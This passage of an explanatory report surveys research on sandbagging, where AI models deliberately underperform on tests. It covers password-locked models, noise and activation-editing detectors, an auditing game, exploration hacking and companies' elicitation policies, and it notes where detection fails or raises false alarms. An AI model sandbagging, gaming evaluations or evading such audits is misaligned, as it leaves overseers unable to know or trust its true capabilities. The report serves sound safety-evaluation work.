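| Fine-tuning an adapter | 39.2 | 21.5 | 55.2 | 34.0 |
| Fine-tuning all the weights | 28.2 | 17.8 | 58.4 | 29.4 |
| Adding random noise to the weights | 15.6 | 15.5 | 0.0 | 0.1 |

Prompting beat fine-tuning on the password-locked models, the opposite of what Greenblatt and colleagues found. This may be partly because they put a worked example in the prompts they used to lock their multiple-choice model, so the model had learned to do badly even when shown one. Fine-tuning may also have had too few demonstrations here, since multiple choice had needed hundreds before. Fine-tuning results varied widely across runs, too. The 28.2 percent is an average of five runs, with a standard deviation of 17 points.

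Scores near 25 percent are also weak evidence of skill, because guessing on four-option questions would do as well. No method in the table, except perhaps the adapter, clearly unlocked the circuit-broken instruct model. A tester who tried only one method on each model could have reached very different conclusions about its skills, depending on the method.

### Shaking the weights

The method in the last row of the table adds random noise to a model's weights. This should make the model worse, but if the model is suppressing a skill, and the suppression is more fragile than the skill, a little noise may improve its performance. An improvement would then be a warning sign, and the tester wouldn't need any correct answers to train on. Early experiments found that noise could raise the scores of models that researchers had prompted or fine-tuned to sandbag, and that this consistently distinguished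 them from ordinary models.

Niyigaba and colleagues got mixed results from adding noise to models prompted to do badly on MMLU, a broad set of multiple-choice questions. Scores rose from 27 to 56 percent for Qwen3-32B and from 24 to 33 for Mistral-24B, but fell slightly for GPT-OSS-20B, from 47 to 46. Llama-3.3-70B rose from 17 to 41 on average, with a standard deviation of 19 points across five trials. Fine-tuning an adapter produced higher scores than noise on all four models, though only barely on Qwen. Noise can therefore reveal a withheld skill, but a lack of improvement is only weak evidence that the model isn't withholding one.

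An improvement is also ambiguous. Taylor and others at the AI Security Institute and elsewhere tried a related method that adds noise to a model's internal activity, and it gave false alarms. They suspect it may respond to skills that a model was merely failing to use. If so, it can't distinguish those skills from ones the model was deliberately withholding.

### An audit of five models

In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025), the same team ran the most realistic test of whether auditors can spot sandbagging models. One group prepared five models, and another tried to work out which were sandbagging. Two underperformed unless the prompt contained a trigger. The other three were harmless, but two of them had odd habits, such as overusing double negatives, that might look suspicious.

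In the first phase the auditors had 160 person-hours to read transcripts, try prompts and examine the models' internal activity. In the second they had 80 more and could also train the models. The table shows how likely they thought it was that each model was sandbagging:

| Model | What it did | First phase | With training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cedar | Sandbagged on many tests | 25% | 96% |
| Oak | Sandbagged on one test | 93% | 49% |
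| Baobab | Harmless | 92% | 92% |
| Maple | Harmless | 91% | 49% |
| Yew | Harmless | 95% | 95% |

A verdict counted as correct if the auditors put the probability of sandbagging at 90 percent or more for a sandbagger, or at 50 percent or less for a harmless model. They got one of five verdicts right in the first phase and two in the second. In each phase they caught one of the two sandbaggers, but they wrongly accused all three harmless models in the first phase and two of them in the second. Their estimates may overstate their real confidence, since the rules rewarded bold ones. But after the first phase they wrote that Cedar was the only model that should be deployed.

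The most instructive mistake involved Yew, a copy of a small public model padded to look larger. The auditors already had the original for comparison, but they expected more of a large model, so Yew's ordinary failures looked deliberate to them. In an easier practice game, where the harmless models had no odd habits, the auditors made no false accusations and caught one of two sandbaggers.

Prompting badly misled the auditors. Many harmless models improved with some prompt or other, including irrelevant ones such as Bible verses, and some improved more than Cedar did. Probes, which are simple statistical tests of a model's internal activity, worked better. The auditors' probes were trained to distinguish a model pretending to be honest from one pretending to be dishonest. Cedar's scores were high across many tests, but double negatives also produced high scores, and the auditors didn't trust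 the probes enough to act on them.

Training on one correct demonstration recovered skills much better. It raised Cedar's score above the one it reached with its password. The auditors ran out of time to try it on Oak's weak test, but Taylor and colleagues later found that it would have raised that score by about 35 percentage points, compared with 13 for the password. The demonstration must therefore have brought out or taught something beyond the skill Oak was hiding, so the size of an improvement is a poor guide to how much a model was withholding.

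Harmless models also improved sometimes. Baobab gained 10 points on difficult science questions, and the auditors' own reference model gained 10 on a reasoning test. An improvement of that size could come from a withheld skill, an unused skill or a small amount of new learning. At tic-tac-toe, most models reached nearly 100 percent after one demonstration because the opponent always played the same moves and they could copy the winning game.

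Taylor and colleagues recommend that developers use training to remove possible sandbagging, and treat detecting it as a separate and harder problem. This seems right for a developer who mainly wants to know what a model can do. Detection still matters for trust, since a model that deliberately hid one skill may be hiding others. Demonstrations on one task also recovered Cedar's skills on other tasks, but this transfer did not help with a model like Oak, which underperformed on only one task.

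### Asking the model

A tester could also ask a model directly whether it is sandbagging. In *Did you lie?* (2026), researchers put 11 yes-or-no questions about sandbagging to ordinary models. Llama-3.3-70B falsely confessed on three and the smaller Llama-3.1-8B on six, while a Gemma model and two GPT-OSS models made no false confessions. A "yes" can therefore be very weak evidence unless the tester knows how readily that model says yes.

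Training a model to report on itself helps somewhat. *Introspection Adapters* (2026) describes an add-on that developers train on models with known behaviours to make a model report what it learned in training. With the add-on, 33.0 percent of responses from Cedar and Oak mentioned something like sandbagging, compared with 15.8 percent from similar models that didn't sandbag, but no response described the actual behaviour.

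One such response roughly doubles the odds that a model is sandbagging. If 5 percent of models sandbagged, it would raise the probability to about 10 percent. More responses would help, but less than if they were independent, since a model prone to false confessions will keep making them.

Scores below chance should in principle be much stronger evidence of withholding than other low scores, because a model needs to know the right answers to avoid them so consistently. *Below-Chance Blindness* tested this with three small models on ten-option questions, where guessing gets 10 percent right. When told to underperform, the models did not score significantly below chance in any of 12 combinations of model and subject, and the lowest score was 15.6 percent.

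Two of the models mostly ignored the instruction to underperform. Llama-3-8B followed it, but by choosing the fifth or sixth option more than half the time, whatever the question. In physics, this raised its accuracy by 33 points on questions where the fifth option was correct. The other two models scored as low as 2.4 percent when told to pick the least likely answer, so they could avoid right answers, but the instruction to underperform didn't prompt them to. The test also raised no false alarms under honest instructions, so it seems safe to use as long as nobody treats a pass as proof that a model isn't withholding skills. An unexplained preference for certain answer positions may be a more useful warning sign in models of this size.

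### Reading and editing internal activity

Two studies from the second half of 2026 looked for the suppression itself. Tan and colleagues made 48 sandbagging models from three open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. They compared each model's average internal activity when it answered honestly and when it sandbagged. The difference between the two averages gives a direction, v, and the honest average has some value, t, along it. They then edited the activity of a sandbagging model at a single layer:

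new activity = old activity + (t − old activity · v) × v

Suppose the activity is just two numbers, (−3, 7), with v = (1, 0) and t = 5. The edit gives (5, 7). It replaces the first number, which tracks sandbagging, and keeps the second, which may include information the model uses to answer the question.

They measured success as the share of lost accuracy that the edit restored. If a model scores 90 percent honestly, 20 percent when sandbagging and 87 percent after the edit, it has recovered 67 of the 70 lost points, or 96 percent. The median recovery was also 96 percent among the 33 models that sandbagged because of a prompt, fine-tuning or reinforcement learning. Of those 33, 28 recovered at least 70 percent, while none of the 15 circuit-broken models did.

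Tan and colleagues attribute the successes to the timing of the edits. Early layers record that the model should sandbag, and a later layer uses this record to determine the answer. An edit between these two steps works, but an earlier one can be overwritten and a later one comes after the answer is determined. In circuit-broken models, the two steps happen together across many layers, so no single edit can come between them. However, inserting the stored internal traces of a password fully restored the skill in these models, and a wrong password in the same format worked about as well as the right one.

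Niyigaba and colleagues grouped attention heads, the components that let a model draw on earlier parts of the text, whose activity varied together across 400 questions. When models sandbagged, connections within the groups became sparser in all 16 comparisons, across four models and four ways of forming the groups. But the decreases were small, between 0.3 and 1.7 percentage points, and just rewording the honest instructions changed the figure by up to 0.24.

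Switching off the heads that lost the most connections recovered more skill than switching off random ones, and lowered honest accuracy by at most 1.25 points. Training only those heads brought the two password-locked Mistral models to about 52 percent, far above what ordinary fine-tuning achieved. But Niyigaba and colleagues got nearly the same result, or better, by writing the start of the model's answer, which requires no training.

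Both methods rely on comparing a model when it is honest and when it is sandbagging. Researchers who built the model can arrange this. An auditor who suspects a model can try instructing it to answer honestly and dishonestly, but doesn't know whether uninstructed sandbagging would use the same internal mechanisms. Neither study's recovery figures measure how often its method would wrongly flag an ordinary model.

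### How much is a locked model like a natural one?

A skill that a model was trained to hide may be easier to recover than one that was never called for. Greenblatt and colleagues point out that they had trained the locked models to perform well with the password, so the skill was fresh and prominent. A skill picked up from scattered pages of pretraining text may be much less fresh or prominent. Their locks could also depend on a very simple rule, whereas a natural failure to use a skill may depend on the context in complicated ways. A locked model that imitates a weak one still gets some answers right, which reinforcement learning can reward.

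Fine-tuned locks may also be fragile because fine-tuning often makes only shallow changes. To test this, Greenblatt and colleagues trained small models on simple number functions, with the lock present from the start of training in some models and added later in others. The models locked from the start took two to four times as many demonstrations to unlock, but they all eventually unlocked.

A locked skill may be harder to elicit than an unused one because the model was trained to fail, whereas Tolman's rats were never trained to take wrong turns. If a model does badly at a puzzle only because the prompt is unclear, a better prompt should be enough, but ordinary prompts did not unlock Greenblatt and colleagues' models. Their experiments may therefore make prompting look less effective than it is for unused skills, and fine-tuning more effective.

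Models prompted to sandbag have a different weakness as test cases. *An Empirical Study of Methods for SFTing Opaque Reasoning* found that training removed this sandbagging only by making the model less likely to follow its instructions in general, not by giving it an aversion to sandbagging. The same training might have no effect on a model that sandbags for another reason. The researchers wanted to check this on models trained to sandbag, but had trouble making any whose sandbagging survived even weak countermeasures.

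A model that sandbags for reasons of its own could be easier or harder to detect than any of these models. Taylor and colleagues note that it might reason about its strategy in writing, where a monitor could read it, which was unnecessary for their locked models. It might also adapt to whatever the tester tries. Locked models are probably a much better guide to more ordinary cases, in which a dishonest developer trains a model to fail certain tests or an honest one accidentally hides a dangerous skill while trying to delete it.

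Greenblatt and colleagues suggest building models closer to the natural cases, for example by hiding a skill that a model shows only occasionally, or one that emerges when it combines several simpler skills. If demonstrations recovered these skills as easily as they recovered password-locked ones, there would be much better reason to rely on demonstrations when nobody knows the password or whether there is one.

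## Estimating what a model can do before release, 2023–2026

A test score gives a lower bound on what a model can do. To decide whether to release the model, the developer needs an upper bound on what anyone could get it to do, including people with better prompts, more time or worse intentions than the tester.

### A hundred attempts and a hundred thousand

Suppose a model writes a working attack program once in 10,000 attempts. A tester who makes 100 attempts has about a 1 percent chance of seeing a success (1 − 0.9999¹⁰⁰, the pass@k formula with k = 100 and p = 0.0001). If users make 100,000 attempts after release, they will get about ten successes on average, and the chance of at least one is 99.995 percent.

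If a model fails a task *n* times in a row, its true success rate could still be as high as about 3 ÷ *n*, at 95 percent confidence. After 100 failures, the rate could still be nearly 3 percent, which would give users about 3,000 successes in 100,000 attempts. To be equally confident that users would average no more than one success in that many attempts, a tester would need about 300,000 straight failures, which would cost $3 million for a single task at $10 an attempt.

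These figures assume that attempts are independent, which they often aren't. Suppose one wording in 10,000 works every time and the rest never work. A tester who repeats one wording 300,000 times learns only about that wording. If 1,000 users each repeat their own wording 100 times, their 100,000 attempts amount to 1,000 independent ones, and the chance that anyone succeeds falls to about 10 percent. But once someone posts a working prompt online, everyone else can succeed on the first try.

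Making many attempts also helps only people who can recognise a success. Someone trying to break into a computer can run each program and see whether it works. Someone who collects 10,000 laboratory procedures, one of them correct, may have no way to tell which it is without testing them. If each trial takes a week, they could test about 50 in a year and would have a 0.5 percent chance of finding it. If a rough check let them discard 99 percent of the wrong procedures without a trial, about one in 100 of those left would be correct, and in a large collection 50 trials would find a correct one about 40 percent of the time.

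*Model evals for dangerous capabilities*, a forum post on testing practice, recommends giving a model many attempts at a task when people might misuse it that way, as in coding. In other cases, it also accepts weaker techniques such as self-consistency, which takes the model's most common answer. Self-consistency seems reasonable when users couldn't tell a rare success from the failures, but testers who use it will almost never see a rare success either.

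### Standing in for the attacker and for the model

In *When does capability elicitation bound risk?*, Redwood Research defines a capability evaluation as a procedure that produces an upper bound on risk. The developer chooses a measure of risk, such as the number of backdoors (hidden ways in) that a model inserts into company code each month. It then builds a similar but safer task, elicits the model's best performance on it, and extrapolates to real use. In one experiment, a red team (people playing the attackers) prompted models to slip backdoors past a monitoring system. The researchers then conservatively estimated how many backdoors the models might insert in real use.

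Redwood Research distinguishes two purposes of elicitation. Human-bounding elicitation estimates what a person could achieve by prompting or modifying the model, with a red team standing in for that person. Generalization-bounding elicitation estimates what the model itself might do if real use brings out behaviour that the tests did not. For this second purpose, the developer needs a version of the model that behaves at least as dangerously as the deployed model might.

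Human-bounding elicitation is easier to judge because it mostly involves comparing people. Redwood Research gives the example of a red team of 100 full-time contractors, who would probably be more numerous and more skilled than the lone-wolf terrorists they stand in for. If each contractor made 50 attempts a day, the team would take 20 days to match the 100,000 attempts in the earlier example.

However, no red team can reproduce the work of everyone who will work on a publicly released model over the next few years. Redwood Research therefore limits the argument to a fixed set of conditions and suggests repeating the evaluation as methods improve. This works only while the developer keeps the weights secure. Once the weights are public, the developer can no longer withdraw the model, even if it finds that new methods have made the model dangerous.

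### Prompting or fine-tuning

To elicit a dangerous skill, developers often prompt a "helpful-only" version of the model, which is trained to follow instructions but not to refuse harmful ones. They can use the same version to test many skills. But to treat a score as an upper bound on the model's ability, they have to list the ways the model might underperform, argue that helpful-only training removed most of them, and give separate reasons to think the rest are unlikely.

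If helpful-only training includes some dangerous tasks, an aversion to harm would probably show up throughout, so training should remove it. Sandbagging is harder to remove because a model could do it only on the few tests that matter most. The model might also imitate people too closely. For example, if a tester asks it to fool a probe of its internal activity, it might write what a person would write and never look for a method that only a model could use.

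Redwood Research suggests looking for three kinds of evidence that a model isn't sandbagging: it can't think of sandbagging strategies, its scores follow the trend from smaller models, and its scores fall as usual on harder problems. The first is now harder to establish, because models often suspect that they are being tested, whereas Redwood Research thought that models of the time could barely reason about such deception. The other two are useful only where testers know what score to expect, and nobody knows how well a model should be able to fool a probe.

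If a model sandbags on only a few important tasks, the gap in its abilities may look suspicious. A model that underperforms at research in general has to keep doing so while a large team of engineers tries to make it better at research.

The alternative is to fine-tune the model on some dangerous tasks and test it on others. This works only if a model that would sandbag on the test tasks also sandbags on the training tasks, and if training then stops it from sandbagging on both. With few tasks, the first condition can fail by chance. Redwood Research gives the example of ten tasks split at random into five for training and five for testing. The chance that the training half includes none of the tasks the model sandbags on is 50 percent if there is one such task, 22 percent if there are two, and 8 percent if there are three.

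Training also needs a signal that favours the model's best work, and human demonstrations may not provide one. On RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks, AI agents ran the scoring program about eight times as often as human experts did, so training an agent to copy the experts might make it worse. Reinforcement learning does not have this problem, but a model could deliberately avoid promising strategies so that training never rewards them. Researchers call this exploration hacking. A supervisor can tell the model to try a particular strategy, but only one the supervisor has already thought of.

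A model might imitate demonstrations perfectly in training and still underperform on the test, because it can recognise its own writing. One possible remedy is to insert human-written passages into the model's answers at irregular points during training, so that it can't predict which kind of text comes next.

Redwood Research doesn't think companies need to deal with all of this yet, and accepts simplifications that are clear and well motivated. This is sensible advice for a company with limited time, but each simplification adds an assumption, so the estimated upper bound could be too low.

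### Deciding which failures count

METR (2024), an organisation that evaluates AI models, published more practical guidance. Its aim is to measure the capabilities "likely to be accessible with plausible amounts of post-training enhancement", without making the tester carry out every enhancement first. The tester improves the model's prompts, tools and training on one set of tasks, then runs it on another and sorts the remaining failures:

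| Kind of failure | Example | What the tester does |
|---|---|---|
| Spurious | The model refuses, or a bug cuts off its instructions | Fixes it and reruns the task, or counts it as a success |
| Real | The model misunderstands a difficult technical idea | Tries to fix it on the practice tasks, but lets it stand on the test |
| Tradeoff | The model checks its work so carefully that it runs out of its text allowance | Treats it as spurious, or fixes it on the practice tasks and lets any remaining failures stand |

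Suppose a model solves 8 of 20 tasks, refuses 5 and makes real mistakes on 7. Its raw score is 40 percent, or 65 percent if the tester counts refusals as successes. The higher score assumes the model would have completed every task it refused, so rerunning those tasks without refusals gives better evidence. METR's *Autonomy evals guide* acknowledges that the method can overestimate a model's abilities if testers wrongly treat some failures as spurious.

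METR deliberately makes it easier to raise a score than to lower it, which is the right bias for someone who needs an upper bound. Testers may not use their discretion over reruns to reduce the total, and may rerun a suspicious success only if there is a clear bug or the task has become easier for people too. METR also warns that scores of 0, 9, 1, 2, 0 and 8 on a ten-point task may mean that the instructions are ambiguous or that the software sometimes crashes, and that frequent failures on easy tasks suggest poor elicitation.

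At the end, the testers declare that they know of no easy way to improve the model's performance dramatically, and that their safety margin is large enough. They don't have to rule out that another team could try 100 strategies and find one that works. No tester could honestly rule that out, but after a release thousands of people may do this kind of search. METR described its recommendations as informed guesses and had not yet tested whether failures fall into these three groups.

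### What the EU code requires

The European Union's AI Act regulates general-purpose AI models, and a code of practice explains how developers can comply. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), companies can also comply in other ways. The Act's rules for these models took effect in August 2025, and the European Commission gained the power to enforce them on August 2, 2026.

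The safety chapter of the *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025) requires companies that sign it to use elicitation methods that "minimise the risk of under-elicitation" and the risk of deception by the model, such as sandbagging. At a minimum, they must match "the model elicitation capabilities of misuse actors" and the tools that the model will have in ordinary use. Matching misuse actors is a human-bounding standard in Redwood Research's sense. The code sets no comparable minimum for deception by the model. It lists fine-tuning, better prompts, tools and more computing power during the test as possible elicitation methods.

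The code is more specific about resources. Evaluation teams need suitable access to the model, including its internal activity where appropriate and the version with the fewest safeguards, and engineers who can find the bugs and refusals that lower scores. At least 20 business days is appropriate for most evaluations. A company must usually also bring in independent evaluators, unless the model is no riskier than one already judged safe or the company has searched and found nobody qualified.

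A signatory must also include a safety margin when it decides whether a risk is acceptable. The margin has to allow for later improvements in capability, for under-elicitation and for the accuracy of similar assessments in the past. The code requires the margin to be "appropriate" but doesn't set a size. The signatory explains its choice to the EU's AI Office and describes the foreseeable conditions under which its reasoning would no longer hold. The public may see only a summary, so outsiders may be unable to check whether the margin was large enough.

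In November 2025 the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* compared these requirements with what companies had reported. It noted that Anthropic's cyber evaluations of Claude Sonnet 4.5 used flexible limits on the length of the model's work, and that some of the company's evaluations of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks reported pass@5. If a model succeeds at a task once in 10,000 attempts, five attempts have only about a 0.05 percent chance of revealing that skill. But a small number of attempts may represent the threat quite well in these fields if a novice couldn't recognise the rare correct answer.

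### What the companies promise

METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* found provisions on elicitation in the policies of seven companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. These provisions differ a lot and have changed.

Anthropic once required itself to use 1 percent of compute for elicitation and to keep a sixfold buffer before a dangerous threshold, according to the change log in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026). In October 2024 the company replaced these numerical rules with a requirement to "match expected efforts of potential adversaries" and to estimate informally how later research would improve a model's performance. It explained that specific methods go out of date and that the science could not support a precise buffer.

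Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026, and the July version mentions elicitation only in its record of past changes. Anthropic now promises regular risk reports that set out its evidence and reasoning, and says it will "put significant effort into investigating" the case for risk. This lets evaluators use the best methods available, and a good report could explain much more than a fixed percentage. But the earlier minimum of 1 percent of compute, though arbitrary, gave people a specific commitment to check.

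OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has more detailed rules on elicitation. OpenAI tests a version that almost never refuses, with the most capable settings and the best available scaffolding, and adjusts the effort to the access attackers would have. If it planned to release the weights, for example, it would also fine-tune the model. Even then, it treats any single round of elicitation as "a lower bound, rather than a ceiling". If a model sandbags, OpenAI plans to find a method that overcomes it or to use "a conservative upper bound" on what the model would otherwise have scored.

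OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* (May 2026) explains that, in practice, a margin has sometimes meant treating a model as having crossed a threshold because the company could not rule this out, even without direct evidence. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) similarly states that the company treats all three models in that family, including the smaller and cheaper ones, as having high capability in cybersecurity and in biology and chemistry. OpenAI concluded that none of them reached the high threshold for AI self-improvement.

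A month later, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that, after internal tests and expert assessments of its upcoming Astra model, it "cannot rule out critical cyber capabilities". If a model reaches this higher level, OpenAI's framework requires the company to halt further development until it has specified adequate safeguards.

This approach addresses the gap between lower and upper bounds by letting the developer act before testers have seen a dangerous success. But ruling out a skill gets harder as models improve and the available tests become too easy. If OpenAI can never rule out that a new model has crossed a threshold, it will treat every new model as having crossed it, and the threshold will no longer distinguish one model from another.

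On April 17, 2026, Google DeepMind introduced Tracked Capability Levels in some areas, according to a later update to its original post (Google DeepMind, 2025). *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a newsletter's summary of the change, explains that these levels trigger an assessment and proportionate safeguards before a model reaches a critical level. Suppose the critical level corresponds to 80 percent on some test and the tracked level to 60 percent. A model capable of scoring 80 percent would then trigger these measures even if the testers' methods brought out only 60 percent.

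### Choosing a safety margin

A developer could base its margin on the errors in past estimates. METR recommends having a second team try to improve on a test result, and later comparing the model's actual performance with the testers' projections. The EU code similarly refers to the accuracy of past assessments.

Suppose people later raised the scores of five earlier models by 3, 5, 6, 8 and 15 points. A new model scores 45 percent, and the developer considers 60 percent dangerous. Adding a margin of 8 points, which would have been enough for four of the five earlier models, puts the new model at 53 percent, below the threshold. Adding 15 points, enough for all five, puts it at the threshold. The decision depends on how much weight the developer gives the 15-point gain, and five models are too few to show how common such large gains are.

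Past gains can also be a poor guide because a small change in method sometimes has a large effect. Vergara-Browne and colleagues' tiny program more than doubled a base model's score on school mathematics. A finished model usually has less room for such easy gains, but the example shows why a margin of a few points can be too small when elicitation has been weak. Comparable experiments would help developers choose better margins, and the AI Security Institute's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* is an attempt to make them more rigorous.

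A developer that tests more often can use a smaller margin. If new methods add about one point a month, it needs a margin of six points when it retests every six months, but only three when it retests every three months. In 2024 Anthropic nevertheless lengthened its testing interval from three months of accumulated improvements to six, because the shorter interval had led its teams to put frequent evaluations ahead of thorough ones. A hurried test may miss more capability than three months of new methods would add.

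### Reporting the effort with the score

A single score after fine-tuning hides how hard it was to obtain. In this invented example, two models start with the same score and reach the same score after 1,000 demonstrations:

| Correct demonstrations used | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 20% |
| 1 | 70% | 20% |
| 10 | 73% | 24% |
| 100 | 75% | 45% |
| 1,000 | 78% | 78% |

Someone who could write ten good demonstrations would get 73 percent from Model A and only 24 percent from Model B. A report that gave only the first or last row would hide this difference and make the models look equally dangerous. To use such a table, a developer would have to estimate how many demonstrations an attacker could produce, which is easier to discuss than whether the model "really" has the skill.

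Testers could add the excess description length to each row, since some demonstrations teach a model more than others. Donoway and colleagues designed the measure so that a developer can calculate it from the losses on the first pass through the training data and the loss on a separate test set, so a company that already fine-tunes its models for evaluation would have little extra work to do. It should use the same training method throughout and average several runs with the examples in different orders, because the method and the order both affect the result. An average below zero would be a useful warning that training made the model worse at new examples, so its score after training is a poor guide to what it can do.

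### When elicitation teaches the skill

The main objection to heavy fine-tuning is that it can overstate the danger by giving the model a skill it never had. Redwood Research gives the example of testing whether a model can hide bad behaviour until it sees the date 2024. If a developer trains the model on this task, the model may easily learn it. Even GPT-2, a much weaker model from 2019, probably could. Passing the test afterwards would show almost nothing about what the model could do before fine-tuning.

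The developer can reduce the risk of an overestimate by making the training tasks less like the test, but this increases the risk of an underestimate because the model has more opportunity to sandbag only on the test. No amount of training avoids both risks.

How much the objection matters depends on who else could do the same training. If the weights will be public, attackers can fine-tune the model too, so a skill they could teach it is part of the risk. The test would overstate that risk if it used expert demonstrations that attackers couldn't obtain. If users can only send prompts, a score after training on 1,000 expert demonstrations probably exceeds what most of them could achieve. The score may still be relevant because, as METR notes, somebody could steal the model or an employee could modify it.

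Comparing a new model with an older one would help show how much the training taught it. METR already recommends running the whole procedure on a familiar reference model to see whether the score is reasonable. Suppose both models score 20 percent before training and the new one scores 78 percent after it. If an older model that lacks the skill reaches 75 percent with the same demonstrations, the training probably taught the new model most of it. If the older model reaches only 28 percent, the new model must have already had something important that the older one lacked.

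A new model that learns a dangerous skill from a few demonstrations may not have had that skill already. It might learn quickly because it has related knowledge. Marosi and Antal's chess models quickly learned replies they had not fully mastered before, because of their extensive existing knowledge of chess. Whether the model already had the skill matters less to a developer about to publish the weights than to a psychologist, since an attacker with the same few demonstrations could teach the model just as quickly.
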